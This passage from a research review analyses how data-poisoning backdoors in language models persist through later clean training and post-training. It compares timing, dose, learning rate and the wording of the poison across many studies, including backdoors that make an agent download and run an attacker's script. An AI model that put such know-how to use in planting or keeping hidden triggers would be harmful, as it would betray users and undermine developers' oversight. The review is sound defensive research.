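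Clean training after the poison had a clearer effect. When the researchers put the poison first and then continued with ordinary instructions, ASR fell almost to zero by 100,000 samples, regardless of how many poisoned samples the model had seen. A caption gives the length of this training as 32,000 steps, but 100,000 samples at the stated batch size of 32 make 3,125 steps, so the caption is probably off by a factor of ten. In pretraining, about 3,000 clean steps had weakened the Pythia backdoors without a comparable collapse. That contrast would be much less striking if the fine-tuning run had really taken ten times as many steps.

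The two experiments differ in model, payload, clean data, batch size and learning rate, so the contrast doesn't prove that backdoors from pretraining are more persistent. The Llama result also doesn't show that dose is irrelevant to persistence, because every backdoor had almost disappeared by the end. A strong backdoor that took 80,000 samples to disappear would look the same at that point as a weak one that took 5,000.

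Moving the poison also changes what the model learns afterwards, and that can matter more than how it learned the original behaviour. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests this with ordinary facts and no triggers. The researchers taught a model one fact and then ten others, using either repeated statements or varied examples at each stage. Accuracy on the first fact was 8–9% when the later facts were taught with repeated statements and 44–48% when they were taught with varied examples. The method used to teach the first fact changed these figures by less than four points. Learning a backdoor differs from learning a fact, but the result suggests that an apparent effect of early poison may be an effect of the later data.

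### When the learning rate falls during training

The learning rate stayed constant in those fine-tuning runs. Developers usually lower it during a stage, so moving the poison also changes how strongly the model trains on it. That is why late poison mostly failed in Souly and colleagues' runs with a falling rate.

Moving the poison can also greatly change the size of the training steps taken on it. The learning rate started at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and fell linearly. If it reached zero at the end, the model trained on the last 200 of 10,000 samples at an average of 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 1% of the starting rate. The same number of poisoned samples at the start got about 99%, so their steps were about a hundred times larger. Shuffled poison averaged half the starting rate, which was evidently enough to keep it effective.

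The low learning rate at the end of a real training run makes late poison harder to install, but it also helps an installed backdoor persist, because the clean updates that follow are small too. The Pythia experiment removes the first effect by holding the learning rate equal while the poison arrives. Removing the second would require equal rates during the clean training as well.

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, studied decentralised training, in which several parties each hold some of a model's layers. One party secretly altered its own layers while the group fine-tuned a 1-billion-weight Llama model on finance questions. When it made the alteration in small portions, the model complied with 94% of unsafe prompts containing the trigger, and still complied with more than 60% after 500 further updates of safety training. When it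 made the whole alteration at the beginning, safety training erased the backdoor.

The gradual version spread the insertion out and also finished later, so less ordinary fine-tuning followed it. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences helped. It also changed the weights directly instead of training on poisoned examples, and it used a single small model. It is suggestive evidence about data poisoning at best, but it does give a reason not to treat "early" and "all at once" as the same condition.

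### Earlier evidence from federated learning

The question of when to insert a backdoor predates work on large language models. In federated learning, many devices train copies of a shared model on their own data, and a server averages their changes in repeated rounds. A malicious device may take part only briefly, so researchers have for years measured how long a backdoor lasts after the attacker leaves.

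Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, trained a next-word predictor with 10 million weights on Reddit posts. In a single round, one device taught it to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", and they repeated this at different rounds. Backdoors from the very early rounds faded quickly, while those from after round 1,000, when the model was nearly finished learning, lasted a long time. They attribute this to clean updates being large and similar across devices early in training but mostly canceling out later.

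Two details make it hard to isolate the effect of timing in this experiment. The attack works better near the end of training, so the backdoors may not have started out equally strong. The boundary is also uncertain, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues equate round 1,000 with 90% of training time, but one of their figures covers 10,000 rounds.

Later studies mostly found the same pattern. *BaFFLe* (2020), a paper on detecting such attacks, inserted backdoors at rounds 100 and 300 into an image classifier that began to stabilise around round 530. The backdoors lost most of their accuracy within a round. A second model, for handwritten characters, converged more slowly, and its backdoors faded less sharply. *Assisting Backdoor Federated Learning with Whole Population Knowledge Alignment* (2022) found that backdoors inserted in the earliest rounds had lower average success over the next 20 rounds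 than those inserted around round 20. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) found that early insertion made backdoor accuracy lower and slower to grow on small colour photographs, so its main experiments insert the backdoor after the model has converged. This has become a common choice, which leaves relatively little data on early insertion.

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) is often relevant to this debate, but its experiments mainly bear on dose. They varied the number of rounds in which the attacker took part, kept the starting round the same within a task, and recorded the backdoor's lifespan in rounds, with a threshold of 50%. The figures below are for a standard attack on a next-word predictor, with three sets of trigger phrases.

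| Rounds of poisoning | Lifespan, first set | Lifespan, second set | Lifespan, third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11 | 17 | 18 |
| 60 | 18 | 25 | 63 |
| 80 | 44 | 78 | 124 |
| 100 | 55 | 108 | 159 |

Forty rounds were enough to bring backdoor accuracy to 100% for all three sets, but the additional rounds made the backdoor last five to nine times longer. This is the clearest support so far for the idea that poison keeps strengthening a backdoor after ASR has stopped rising. A longer attack may also end later in training, but a shift of up to 60 rounds is small compared with the roughly 2,000 rounds before it.

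Spreading the poison out did not help the backdoor last longer in this setting. When the attacker took part in every other round instead of every round, the backdoor's lifespan in one test fell from 17 rounds to 11, because clean updates partly erased it between the attacker's rounds. This conflicts with the result for gradual insertion in decentralised training, but the two methods are too different to say which result is more reliable as a guide.

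The backdoor persisted much better in GPT-2, which Zhang and colleagues attacked from round 0, than in the older next-word predictor, which they attacked from round 2,000. This comparison doesn't show that earlier poison persists better, because the round number doesn't measure how much a model had learned before the attack. GPT-2 must have been pretrained, since it already predicted 28.7% of next words correctly at round 0, compared with 16.7% for the other model when its attack began. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference in persistence to GPT-2's larger capacity.

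Which of two attacks lasts longer can also depend on the backdoor accuracy threshold used to measure persistence. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), attackers who took part continuously kept backdoor accuracy at or above 50% for 4 to 10 rounds after they left, compared with 1 to 3 rounds for those who took part intermittently. At a 25% threshold, both kinds of attack lasted between 270 and 390 rounds, and neither consistently lasted longer. The ranking of the Pythia backdoors whose curves crossed also depends on the threshold.

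### What the pretraining experiments have not tried

Early poison seems to fade in the federated studies, while the choice of checkpoint seems to matter little in the Pythia comparison. These results may not conflict, because the studies measured different things at different stages of training. The federated studies tracked backdoors after the attack, and their early rounds came before the model had learned its main task. The Pythia comparison measured how fast models learned a backdoor, and its earliest checkpoint was a quarter of the way through pretraining, when a language model can already write fluent text. A backdoor from the first few thousand steps, when the model is still learning common words and grammar, could behave quite differently.

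Newer pretraining work covers another model family but does not settle the question. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a set of English and French models trained with two harmless triggers that switch the output to French or German. The developers spread the poison throughout the pretraining data, so there is no early and late version to compare. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) comes closer. It used continued pretraining to add new backdoors to the Gaperon models, which already had the language-switching ones, and measured natural forgetting with a control model that received only clean data. But the older and newer backdoors have different kinds of payload, so if one set outlasted the other, timing and payload would be equally plausible explanations.

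Researchers can vary timing with less compute by testing several insertion points in one training run. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) fits many experiments into one pretraining run of a model with 1 billion weights. For one experiment, the researchers inserted three marked batches, at steps 30,001, 50,001 and 70,001, and tracked the model's loss on each batch during training. They also put two backdoors into the same run, but spread that poison through the data. A small change to the design would give each of the three batches its own trigger. Each backdoor could then be tested after the same number of clean steps, although the learning rate would still be lower for the later ones unless the researchers held it constant.

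All of the checkpoint evidence comes from one Pythia model and one payload, the German switch. This payload may be unusually easy to learn, because a model that has read German only needs to connect the trigger to something it can already do. The threshold for getting a tool-using agent to issue unauthorised commands was many times higher than for a simple switch, and a checkpoint at step 35,000 might not yet have the skills that such a payload requires.

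The poisoned checkpoints also did not go through the instruction fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning that a released model would receive. Souly and colleagues tried only a short imitation of this on Pythia, with 250 updates that taught the model to answer German questions in English, which directly opposed the payload. Ordinary post-training doesn't usually oppose the payload this directly, and it can even reveal a backdoor, as it did in Hu and colleagues' models.

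## Pretraining poison followed by a full clean post-training pipeline

A backdoor planted in web text reaches a chatbot's users only if it survives the training that follows pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) say their paper, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, was the first to follow pretraining poison through that later training. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of those tokens and was inserted at random positions. They then fine-tuned every model on clean conversations and on safe replies to harmful requests, and finished with DPO on the same data.

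The poison consisted of imitation chats between a user and an assistant. Every chatbot has a chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. An outsider wouldn't know which template a developer will choose, so Zhang and colleagues wrote the poison in the templates of five existing models and trained their own models on a different one. The behaviour therefore had to carry over to an unfamiliar format to survive.

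They tested four payloads, each in separate models.

| Payload | Trigger needed | Result after fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of triggered replies |
| Repeating the private text in its prompt | Yes | The larger models leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten extraction request |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent difference from clean models |
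| Favouring one product, or one false fact, over another | No | A consistent shift towards the planted answer |

The last of these is not a backdoor in the strict sense, because it affects anyone who asks about the subject.

Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has a measurable effect after post-training, compared with an unpoisoned model. This is a weaker standard than the one used so far, since a backdoor that had lost nine tenths of its strength could still meet it. They had no good way to calculate how much of a backdoor survived, because most of their tests are conversations, which a model can't handle reliably straight after pretraining. For that stage they give only sample outputs. The gibberish attack's success rate after post-training was so close to the maximum that the attack can have lost little strength, at least as measured by ASR.

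The same gap makes the failure of the third payload hard to interpret, since nobody can test for compliance before a model has learned to refuse. Safety training may have removed a working backdoor, or the backdoor may never have installed properly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer because they had trained on only about 5% of the data in a full run of that model family. The trigger still often made replies incoherent after post-training.

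The clean training also worked against this payload most directly. The harmful requests in the poison and the safe replies in the fine-tuning data came from the same public dataset about helpful and harmless replies, so the models were trained to do the opposite of the payload on very similar requests. Nothing in the clean training specifically targeted the other payloads, which were producing gibberish after a trigger and repeating a prompt.

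To find the lowest dose that persists, Zhang and colleagues repeated only the gibberish attack, with the poison cut to 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001% of the tokens. At 0.01% the results resembled those at 0.1%. The effect was still clear after fine-tuning and DPO at 0.001% (a million tokens), but not at 0.0001%. Souly and colleagues needed between 168,000 and 420,000 poisoned tokens (100 to 250 documents) to install a gibberish backdoor. The experiments differ in many details, but a gibberish backdoor doesn't seem to need vastly more poison to survive post-training than to be installed.

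### Training against the payload

Souly and colleagues report two results that look like a direct comparison between stages. They planted the German switch in Pythia during pretraining and in GPT-3.5-turbo during fine-tuning, then trained both models to answer German questions in English. They call this training simulated alignment, with German standing in for harmful behaviour and the English answers for safe replies.

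The attack success rate of GPT-3.5 dropped sharply after 50 to 100 corrective samples, falling below 30% by 100 but not reaching zero. In Pythia, 250 corrective updates brought it almost to zero, whether or not the model had first gone through ordinary instruction fine-tuning. Because the experiments differ in nearly everything besides the stage of poisoning, they are only weak evidence that a backdoor from pretraining is the more fragile of the two.

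| | Pythia-6.9B | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the backdoor | Resumed pretraining | Fine-tuning through OpenAI's service |
| Poisoned samples | Probably thousands (one fully poisoned batch held 1,024) | 90 or 180 among 10,000 |
| Form of the poison | A document that turns to German after the trigger | A question with the trigger, answered in German |
| Clean training before the correction | None, or up to 813 updates on instructions | None |
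| Corrective training | 2,000 samples in batches of 8 | Up to 1,000 samples, one per update |

The learning rates can't be matched either, because OpenAI doesn't disclose its default. Souly and colleagues add that the service probably adjusts only a small number of weights, as LoRA does, which might make the backdoor easy for later training to undo. Pythia received both more poison and more correction, so it is unclear which way the comparison is biased.

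Simulated alignment also acts much more strongly against the backdoor than ordinary clean training does. A clean dataset of English questions and answers contains neither the trigger nor German. Training on it doesn't directly target the model's response to the trigger, so the backdoor weakens only as a side effect of other changes to the weights. Corrective examples directly lower the probability of German in replies to German questions, where German would be most natural.

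Suppose a model's log-odds of answering an English question in German are −6, and the trigger adds 10. With the trigger, the log-odds are 4, a probability of 98%. If corrective training lowers the log-odds of German by 8 in every context, the log-odds with the trigger fall to −4, a probability of about 2%, even though the trigger still adds 10. A low ASR after this kind of training can mean that the model has unlearned the link between the trigger and German, or only that it has become less likely to write German in any context.

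The simulation is a fair model of how post-training would act on a harmful-compliance backdoor, since developers routinely train models to refuse harmful requests, but it is a poor model for payloads the developer never thought to discourage.

### An agent with a poisoned pretraining

Hu and colleagues followed such a payload through more stages than anyone before. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, poisoning only the pretraining data, then turned each into an agent that writes shell commands. Given the trigger, a backdoored agent writes a command that downloads and runs a script controlled by the attacker. The figures below are derived from their published settings.

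| Stage | Data | Updates | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, including the poison | 100 billion tokens | about 122,000 | 1 × 10⁻³ |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 144,000 examples, five passes | about 11,200 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| DPO | 9,369 pairs, three passes | about 220 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reinforcement learning | 200 tasks, ten passes | about 60 batches, each reused several times | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

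The fine-tuning mixture was half command-line tasks and half general instructions, plus about 15,000 safe replies. The DPO pairs were about safety. The reinforcement learning used GRPO, which has the model answer each task several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average.

The experiments used two kinds of trigger. One is a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other is an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name, which can turn up in the user's own request. The results below are the share of about 1,000 test prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts contained the command, averaged over three random seeds. They come from poison that states the rule in prose, because poison that demonstrated the rule in sample conversations mostly failed.

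| Trigger | Model | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | Single attempt, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary | 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary | 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare | 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare | 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
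| Rare | 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Clean models never wrote the command. Poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger, so the effect comes from the poison and depends on the trigger.

The last column shows how much sampling each prompt 32 times inflates the figures. At 4B, the rare string triggered the command in 1.8% of single attempts but at least once on 10.5% of prompts. The inflation would be larger if every prompt were equally susceptible. In one 4B run with a single-attempt rate of 3.96%, equal susceptibility would have produced the command at least once on about 73% of prompts (1 − 0.9604³²), but it appeared on only 20%. On those prompts, it appeared in about a fifth of attempts (3.96 ÷ 20).

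Hu and colleagues justify the measure by noting that an agent in use meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable for estimating risk, but single-attempt success rates are more informative about persistence because they stay further from 100%. For the ordinary string at 4B, those rates were 48.7%, 48.3% and 50.9% after the three stages, so DPO and reinforcement learning left that backdoor about as strong as it was before them.

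### What each stage did

Supervised fine-tuning raises ASR mainly because it teaches the chat template used in the test. Before fine-tuning, the 4B model's ASR averaged 30.2% across three seeds, but one seed was already at 85% and the other two were below 5%. In at least that one run, the model had learned a working backdoor in pretraining and could use it in an unfamiliar format. This fits the idea that clean fine-tuning reveals an existing backdoor, though it doesn't show whether the models in the other two runs had also learned one.

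The post-training stage with the most clean updates, which is also the one most likely to have weakened the backdoor, therefore has no usable baseline. A fair baseline would have required testing the models on text formatted like ordinary documents, as the poisoned pretraining data was.

The numbers are comparable from fine-tuning onwards. DPO changed the 32-attempt rate by at most about one percentage point. It had little opportunity to do more, with 220 updates at a low learning rate on pairs about safety rather than shell commands. Reinforcement learning reduced the weaker backdoors somewhat, for example from 6.9% to 4.0% for the rare string at 1.7B. It may not have done more partly because it can only discourage what the model writes during training. The training tasks did not contain the trigger, and without it the model hardly ever wrote the attacker's command, so there was almost nothing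 to penalize.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite outcome for DPO. Supervised fine-tuning with 2% of the data poisoned produced a backdoor with an ASR above 90%. Clean DPO then deactivated it in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A separate harmfulness-rating model gave overlapping scores to replies with and without the trigger.

This seems to support the timing hypothesis, since the early backdoor survived DPO and the late one did not. But the late backdoor's payload was harmful replies, which preference training normally discourages, whereas the DPO data in Hu and colleagues' pipeline was unrelated to downloading scripts. The amount of poison also differed, with 2% of a fine-tuning set for the late backdoor and 0.1% of 100 billion tokens for the early one. A cleaner test would put the shell-command poison into the fine-tuning data of the same Qwen3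 models, then run the same DPO and reinforcement learning.

The pipeline includes every post-training stage but is small compared with a commercial one. Instella's developers fine-tuned on about 20 times as many examples and used 16 times as many preference pairs. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts, while Hu and colleagues used 200. Hu and colleagues used higher learning rates for DPO and reinforcement learning than those two projects, which partly makes up for the shorter training. They also skipped the further pretraining on selected documents that many developers now add, and they say that nobody knows what happens to poison in that phase.

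### Does a larger model keep more?

In the table, average ASR rises with each increase in model size for both triggers. After reinforcement learning, from the smallest model to the largest, it is 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% for the ordinary string, and 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5% for the rare one. All three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same poison, so the larger models did not get more poison, either in count or as a share of the data. Results varied a lot between seeds, from 24% to 84% at 1.7B with the ordinary string, and some ranges overlap between sizes.

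Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at carrying a rare association through post-training, but their results could also mean that larger models learned the association better to begin with. The differences between sizes were already there after supervised fine-tuning. Over the next two stages, the ordinary-string backdoor kept about 92% of its 32-attempt rate at 0.6B, 93% at 1.7B and all of it at 4B, a much smaller difference than the sevenfold difference in the rates themselves. If size helps a backdoor persist, it must do so mainly during fine-tuning, for which there is no baseline.

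Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, do have a baseline, and they found the opposite trend. They planted a preference for one company over a competitor in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, using poison that made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. Their test compares the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences that differ only in which company they favour. The test works equally well on a freshly pretrained model and on an assistant, so results from the two stages are directly comparable.

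Before post-training, the planted bias was about equally strong in models of every size, particularly at the higher poison rates. After one round of clean supervised fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while models with 709 million weights or more kept less than 15%. The larger models kept less of the bias even though they had received more poisoned tokens. Graf and colleagues trained each model on 40 tokens per weight and kept the poisoned share fixed, so at a 0.1% share the smallest model received about 2.6 million poisoned tokens and the largest about 52 million.

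Several differences could explain the conflict. The planted preference has no trigger, so it affects how the model responds to ordinary text, and clean fine-tuning may change that more easily than a response to a rare cue. A larger model may also absorb more from the same fine-tuning data. The model sizes overlap only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion weights, so the trend could reverse above that range, though no other evidence suggests it does. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked more of their prompts but saw no clear pattern for their other payloads. They trained every model on the same number of tokens, which came to 14 per weight for the 7-billion-weight model and 166 for the smallest. Souly and colleagues object that the largest model was therefore also the least thoroughly trained.

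### Lower doses and the constant count

In their remaining experiments, Hu and colleagues varied the pretraining dose by lowering the share of poison while keeping the corpus at 100 billion tokens. They used the 4B model and the rare-string trigger, with one run per dose.

| Poison share | Poisoned documents | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | Single attempt, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
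| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 22.5% | 24.2% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The top row overstates the effect of dose because it shows the seed with the highest rate of the three at 0.1%. Those seeds averaged 10.5% after reinforcement learning, and the lowest was 3.8%. A tenfold cut in poison reduced the rate about thirteenfold measured against the average, compared with twenty-five-fold measured against the top row. A further twentyfold cut made no visible difference. The effect at the two lower doses is tiny but probably real, since the same models never wrote the command on those tasks without the trigger.

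This seems hard to reconcile with the finding that 250 documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion weights write gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tested small fixed counts in models trained on about 25 tokens per weight. With 250 documents, the rate was 0.0% in all five runs, across three model sizes and both triggers. With 2,500, none of these models exceeded 0.1% at the end of the pipeline.

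Part of the gap comes from counting documents rather than tokens. The poisoned documents in this study average about 200 tokens, so the 250 longer documents that Souly and colleagues used held as much text as about 2,100 of these shorter ones. But matching by tokens doesn't remove the discrepancy, because 2,500 of the shorter documents gave a rate of 1.4% at best.

Post-training might have erased backdoors that had installed properly at low doses. The gibberish results of Zhang and colleagues are the best check on this, because they also followed 100 billion tokens of pretraining with clean fine-tuning and DPO. Their backdoor was about as strong at 0.01% poison as at 0.1%. With 0.01% poison and the same two post-training stages, the shell command appeared on 1.1% of prompts, even with 32 attempts. The two studies differ in corpora, architectures, poison wording and fine-tuning data. Still,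 the gibberish results show that post-training doesn't automatically remove a low-dose backdoor, so measuring after post-training can't explain the whole gap.

That leaves the behaviour itself as the most likely cause. A model only has to stop writing sensibly to produce gibberish, whereas the agent has to write one specific command, including the attacker's address, in a format that the poison never used. With the rare string, it also has to do this in the middle of an unrelated task, as Hu and colleagues removed any test task for that trigger that already involved downloading or installing something. The prompts for the ordinary string were requests to set something up, where running a remote script is close to what the user wants. With the same payload, share of poison and model size, the final rate was 10.5% for the rare string and 92.7% for the ordinary one. The situation in which the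 trigger appears can evidently matter as much as a large change in dose, and *SilentCall* showed that a payload made of commands can need far more examples than a simple switch.

Noise accounts for some of the rest. With 1,000 prompts, 0.8% and 1.4% are 8 and 14 prompts, a difference that chance could easily produce between two identical models. The results for 50,000 poisoned documents are more troubling. All three models below were exposed to the rare-string trigger and went through the whole pipeline.

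| Model | Pretraining tokens | Share of poison | 32-attempt rate after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4B | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

These results don't rise or fall consistently with either the poisoned share or model size. The 1.7B figure is also five times the average for the same model with ten times as many poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, where the three seeds ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%. Shorter pretraining may have strengthened the backdoor because less clean text diluted the poison, but then the effect should have been even larger in the 0.6B model. A simpler explanation is that this seed happened to give an unusually high result. The five zeros at 250 documents are too consistent to be chance, so this payload needs more than 250 short documents. Testing whether the number it needs stays constant as the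 corpus grows, as it did for gibberish, would require several seeds at each count.

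## Experiments that change the variety and wording of the poison

Hu and colleagues wrote their poison in two ways. The backdoors that survived their post-training pipeline came from documents that state, in ordinary prose, that a certain command is the right one to use when the trigger appears. They trained a second set of models on example conversations in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. Each kind of poison made up 0.1% of the same pretraining data, and every model went through the same clean post-training. The table compares the models' average 32-attempt rates after reinforcement learning.

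| Trigger | Model | Stated rule | Example conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | 1.7B | 51.9% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary | 4B | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| Rare | 0.6B | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Rare | 1.7B | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Rare | 4B | 10.5% | 0.0% |

The gap at 4B is too large to be due to chance. With the ordinary string, the weakest of the three stated-rule models reached 87.9%, while the strongest of the three conversation models reached 5.9%. On single attempts, the stated-rule models averaged 50.9% and the conversation models averaged 0.1%.

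Wording could outweigh a large difference in dose. In the sweep of lower doses, a 4B model whose training data included only 2,500 stated-rule documents wrote the command on 1.4% of prompts with the rare string. The conversation models were trained on 200 times as much poison, and none of them exceeded 0.1%. The first figure comes from a single run, but the difference is still real. So the count and share of poisoned examples can be compared between two experiments only if the poison is of a similar kind.

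### A belief or a response pattern

Hu and colleagues suggest that poisoned conversations teach the model a response pattern, which clean conversations about similar tasks can easily overwrite. On this account, poisoned prose teaches something closer to a fact, which the model can draw on when it chooses an action. Clean post-training teaches the model to use its tools but includes nothing that contradicts the fact, so the fact survives. They offer this as one possible explanation, which their data can partly test.

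If clean conversations overwrote the pattern, the backdoor should weaken during supervised fine-tuning. In the 4B conversation models with the ordinary string, the 32-attempt rate instead rose from 0.0% after pretraining to 3.3% after fine-tuning, and was 3.8% after DPO and 3.2% after reinforcement learning. But as with the stated-rule models, the test after pretraining used an unfamiliar chat format, while the poison came in 32 other formats. The backdoor may have worked in those formats and then disappeared during fine-tuning, or it may never have been installed. Testing the freshly pretrained models in one of the 32 formats would show which.

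The main test used file paths that appear in no poisoned document. When the researchers instead tested paths taken from the poison, the conversation models still wrote the command in only about 0.2% of attempts, so the unfamiliar paths don't explain their failure.

Clean conversations do not seem to erase response patterns in every case. The gibberish backdoor of Zhang, Rando and colleagues also came from imitation chats, and it survived clean post-training. Overwriting could still explain the shell-command result, because half of Hu and colleagues' fine-tuning examples were command-line tasks much like those in the poisoned conversations.

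The other half of the explanation, that prose instils a belief, also needs its own test. A model that had learned a fact about the trigger should be able to say what the trigger means when asked, or use the fact in a task that doesn't call for a command. Hu and colleagues recorded only whether the model wrote the command, which it would do with either a belief or a well-generalised habit.

### What a test of variety would require

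The result doesn't show that more varied poison lasts longer, because none of Hu and colleagues' runs changed variety alone. They deliberately varied both the prose documents and the conversations, using the same 10,000 topics for each. The prose came in 50 styles and the conversations in 20, which gives 500,000 possible combinations of topic and style for the prose and 200,000 for the conversations. But the conversations were also spread over 32 chat formats, and the prose used none.

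An experiment on variety would change only how many different situations the poisoned documents describe, keeping the training stage, the number of documents, the number of tokens and the form of the poison the same. Testing narrow and broad poison, each written as prose and as conversations, would give four groups of models. The payload could be harmless, such as the switch to German. At the end of pretraining, researchers would test each model in situations that both the narrow and the broad poison covered, and in situations that neither covered. They would repeat the tests during identical clean training. If variety makes a backdoor more durable, the broad backdoor should fade more slowly even in the shared situations. If variety only makes it work in more places, the broad backdoor should work better in the new situations from the start, and the two backdoors should fade at similar rates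 in the shared ones.

In this design, with a fixed total of 100,000 documents, ten situations get 10,000 documents each, while 10,000 situations get only ten each, so broad poison is a weaker dose in any one situation. The clean text would also need to match across conditions, because Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean examples can strengthen a fixed set of poisoned ones.

The existing evidence on backdoors concerns installation rather than persistence. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports that poisoned fine-tuning sets covering varied topics installed backdoors more effectively than sets of similar examples.

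### Teaching a model a false fact

Researchers have varied diversity more directly when implanting false facts. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that inspired Hu and colleagues' stated-rule poison. A language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and similar documents that take a false claim for granted, and another model then trains on them as if they were more pretraining text. Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts.

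The researchers usually trained models on 40,000 documents per claim. The models adopted most of the claims, but only partly adopted the least plausible ones. After training on documents that say gravity follows an inverse cube law, Claude 3.5 Haiku used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it descriptions of the inverse cube and inverse square laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it picked the inverse square law.

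Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing variety alone in *Believe It or Not*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents each time and changed the number of different prompts used to generate them. In the least varied set, every document paraphrased the same description of the false fact. Variety made little difference when they asked the model about the fact directly, but it helped a great deal when the fact mattered only indirectly. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write software for an oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

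In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed and varied the number of different documents. For the more plausible claims, a much smaller set repeated many times worked as well as 40,000 documents seen once. Repetition worked less well for the least plausible claims. Using 2,000 documents instead of 40,000 reduced the rate at which the model's answers agreed with one such claim from 80% to 50%. Variety mattered more when the training data had to override something the model had already learned.

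Slocum and colleagues also compared documents with conversations. Conversations implanted false facts as well as documents did when the model trained on both the user's and the assistant's words, but they did worse when it trained only on the assistant's words, which is the more usual practice. Pretraining uses every word of a document, so the chat form alone probably doesn't explain why Hu and colleagues' conversations failed. The content may matter more, because the assistant in Slocum and colleagues' conversations states the false fact outright, while the assistant in the poisoned conversations acts on the rule without stating it. Testing poisoned conversations in which the assistant explains the rule would separate the effect of stating it from the effect of writing in prose.

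False facts are only an approximate guide to backdoors, because a backdoor has to stay inactive without its trigger. Slocum and colleagues found that their models mentioned the implanted subject in answers to distantly related questions much more often than the original model did. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text reduced this. So did starting every synthetic document with a marker that was excluded from the training objective, which taught the model to mention the subject mainly after the marker. However, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that measures to reduce such side effects also change how strongly the model holds the false fact.

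### Resisting argument and resisting training

Slocum and colleagues tested how firmly models hold implanted facts by challenging the models in conversation. They told a model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over four turns. Facts implanted through documents mostly survived, except the least plausible ones. Models that had only received the false fact in their prompt often gave it up. Asking the reasoning model Qwen3-32B to think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made no consistent difference.

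A belief that depends on the prompt seems to be weaker than one that does not. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on documents paired with a list of the facts they assume, so that it would believe whatever appeared in such a list. Its beliefs were stronger than those of an ordinary prompted model but did not hold up against push-back over several turns. Beliefs from training on 10,000 documents about a single fact held up better. The first model also had less data per fact (200 to 500 documents), so it is unclear whether prompt dependence explains the difference.

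None of these challenges changes the model's weights, so they don't measure persistence in the sense used for backdoors. A belief can survive an argument and still be erased by a few hundred clean updates, and the reverse is possible too. Slocum and colleagues did train some models on 40,000 paraphrases of a post describing the technique, but they did this before training on the false documents, and the false facts took hold as well as they did without it.

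There is some evidence that descriptions of behavior can still influence a model after later training. In 2026, Anthropic reported training models on documents about different Model Specs, which describe how a model should behave, and then giving the models identical fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values depending on which spec the documents described. But both sets of documents must have been broadly compatible with the same fine-tuning examples, so the experiment does not test whether their influence survives training that opposes it.

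Demonstrations can help too. In another post, Anthropic reports that documents about the intended values, good example responses and a varied set of reinforcement learning environments each made Claude less likely to misbehave in tests unlike its training. Anthropic used the example responses for the same goal as the documents, whereas the clean conversations in Hu and colleagues' pipeline were unrelated to the poison.

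### How much of concentration is coverage

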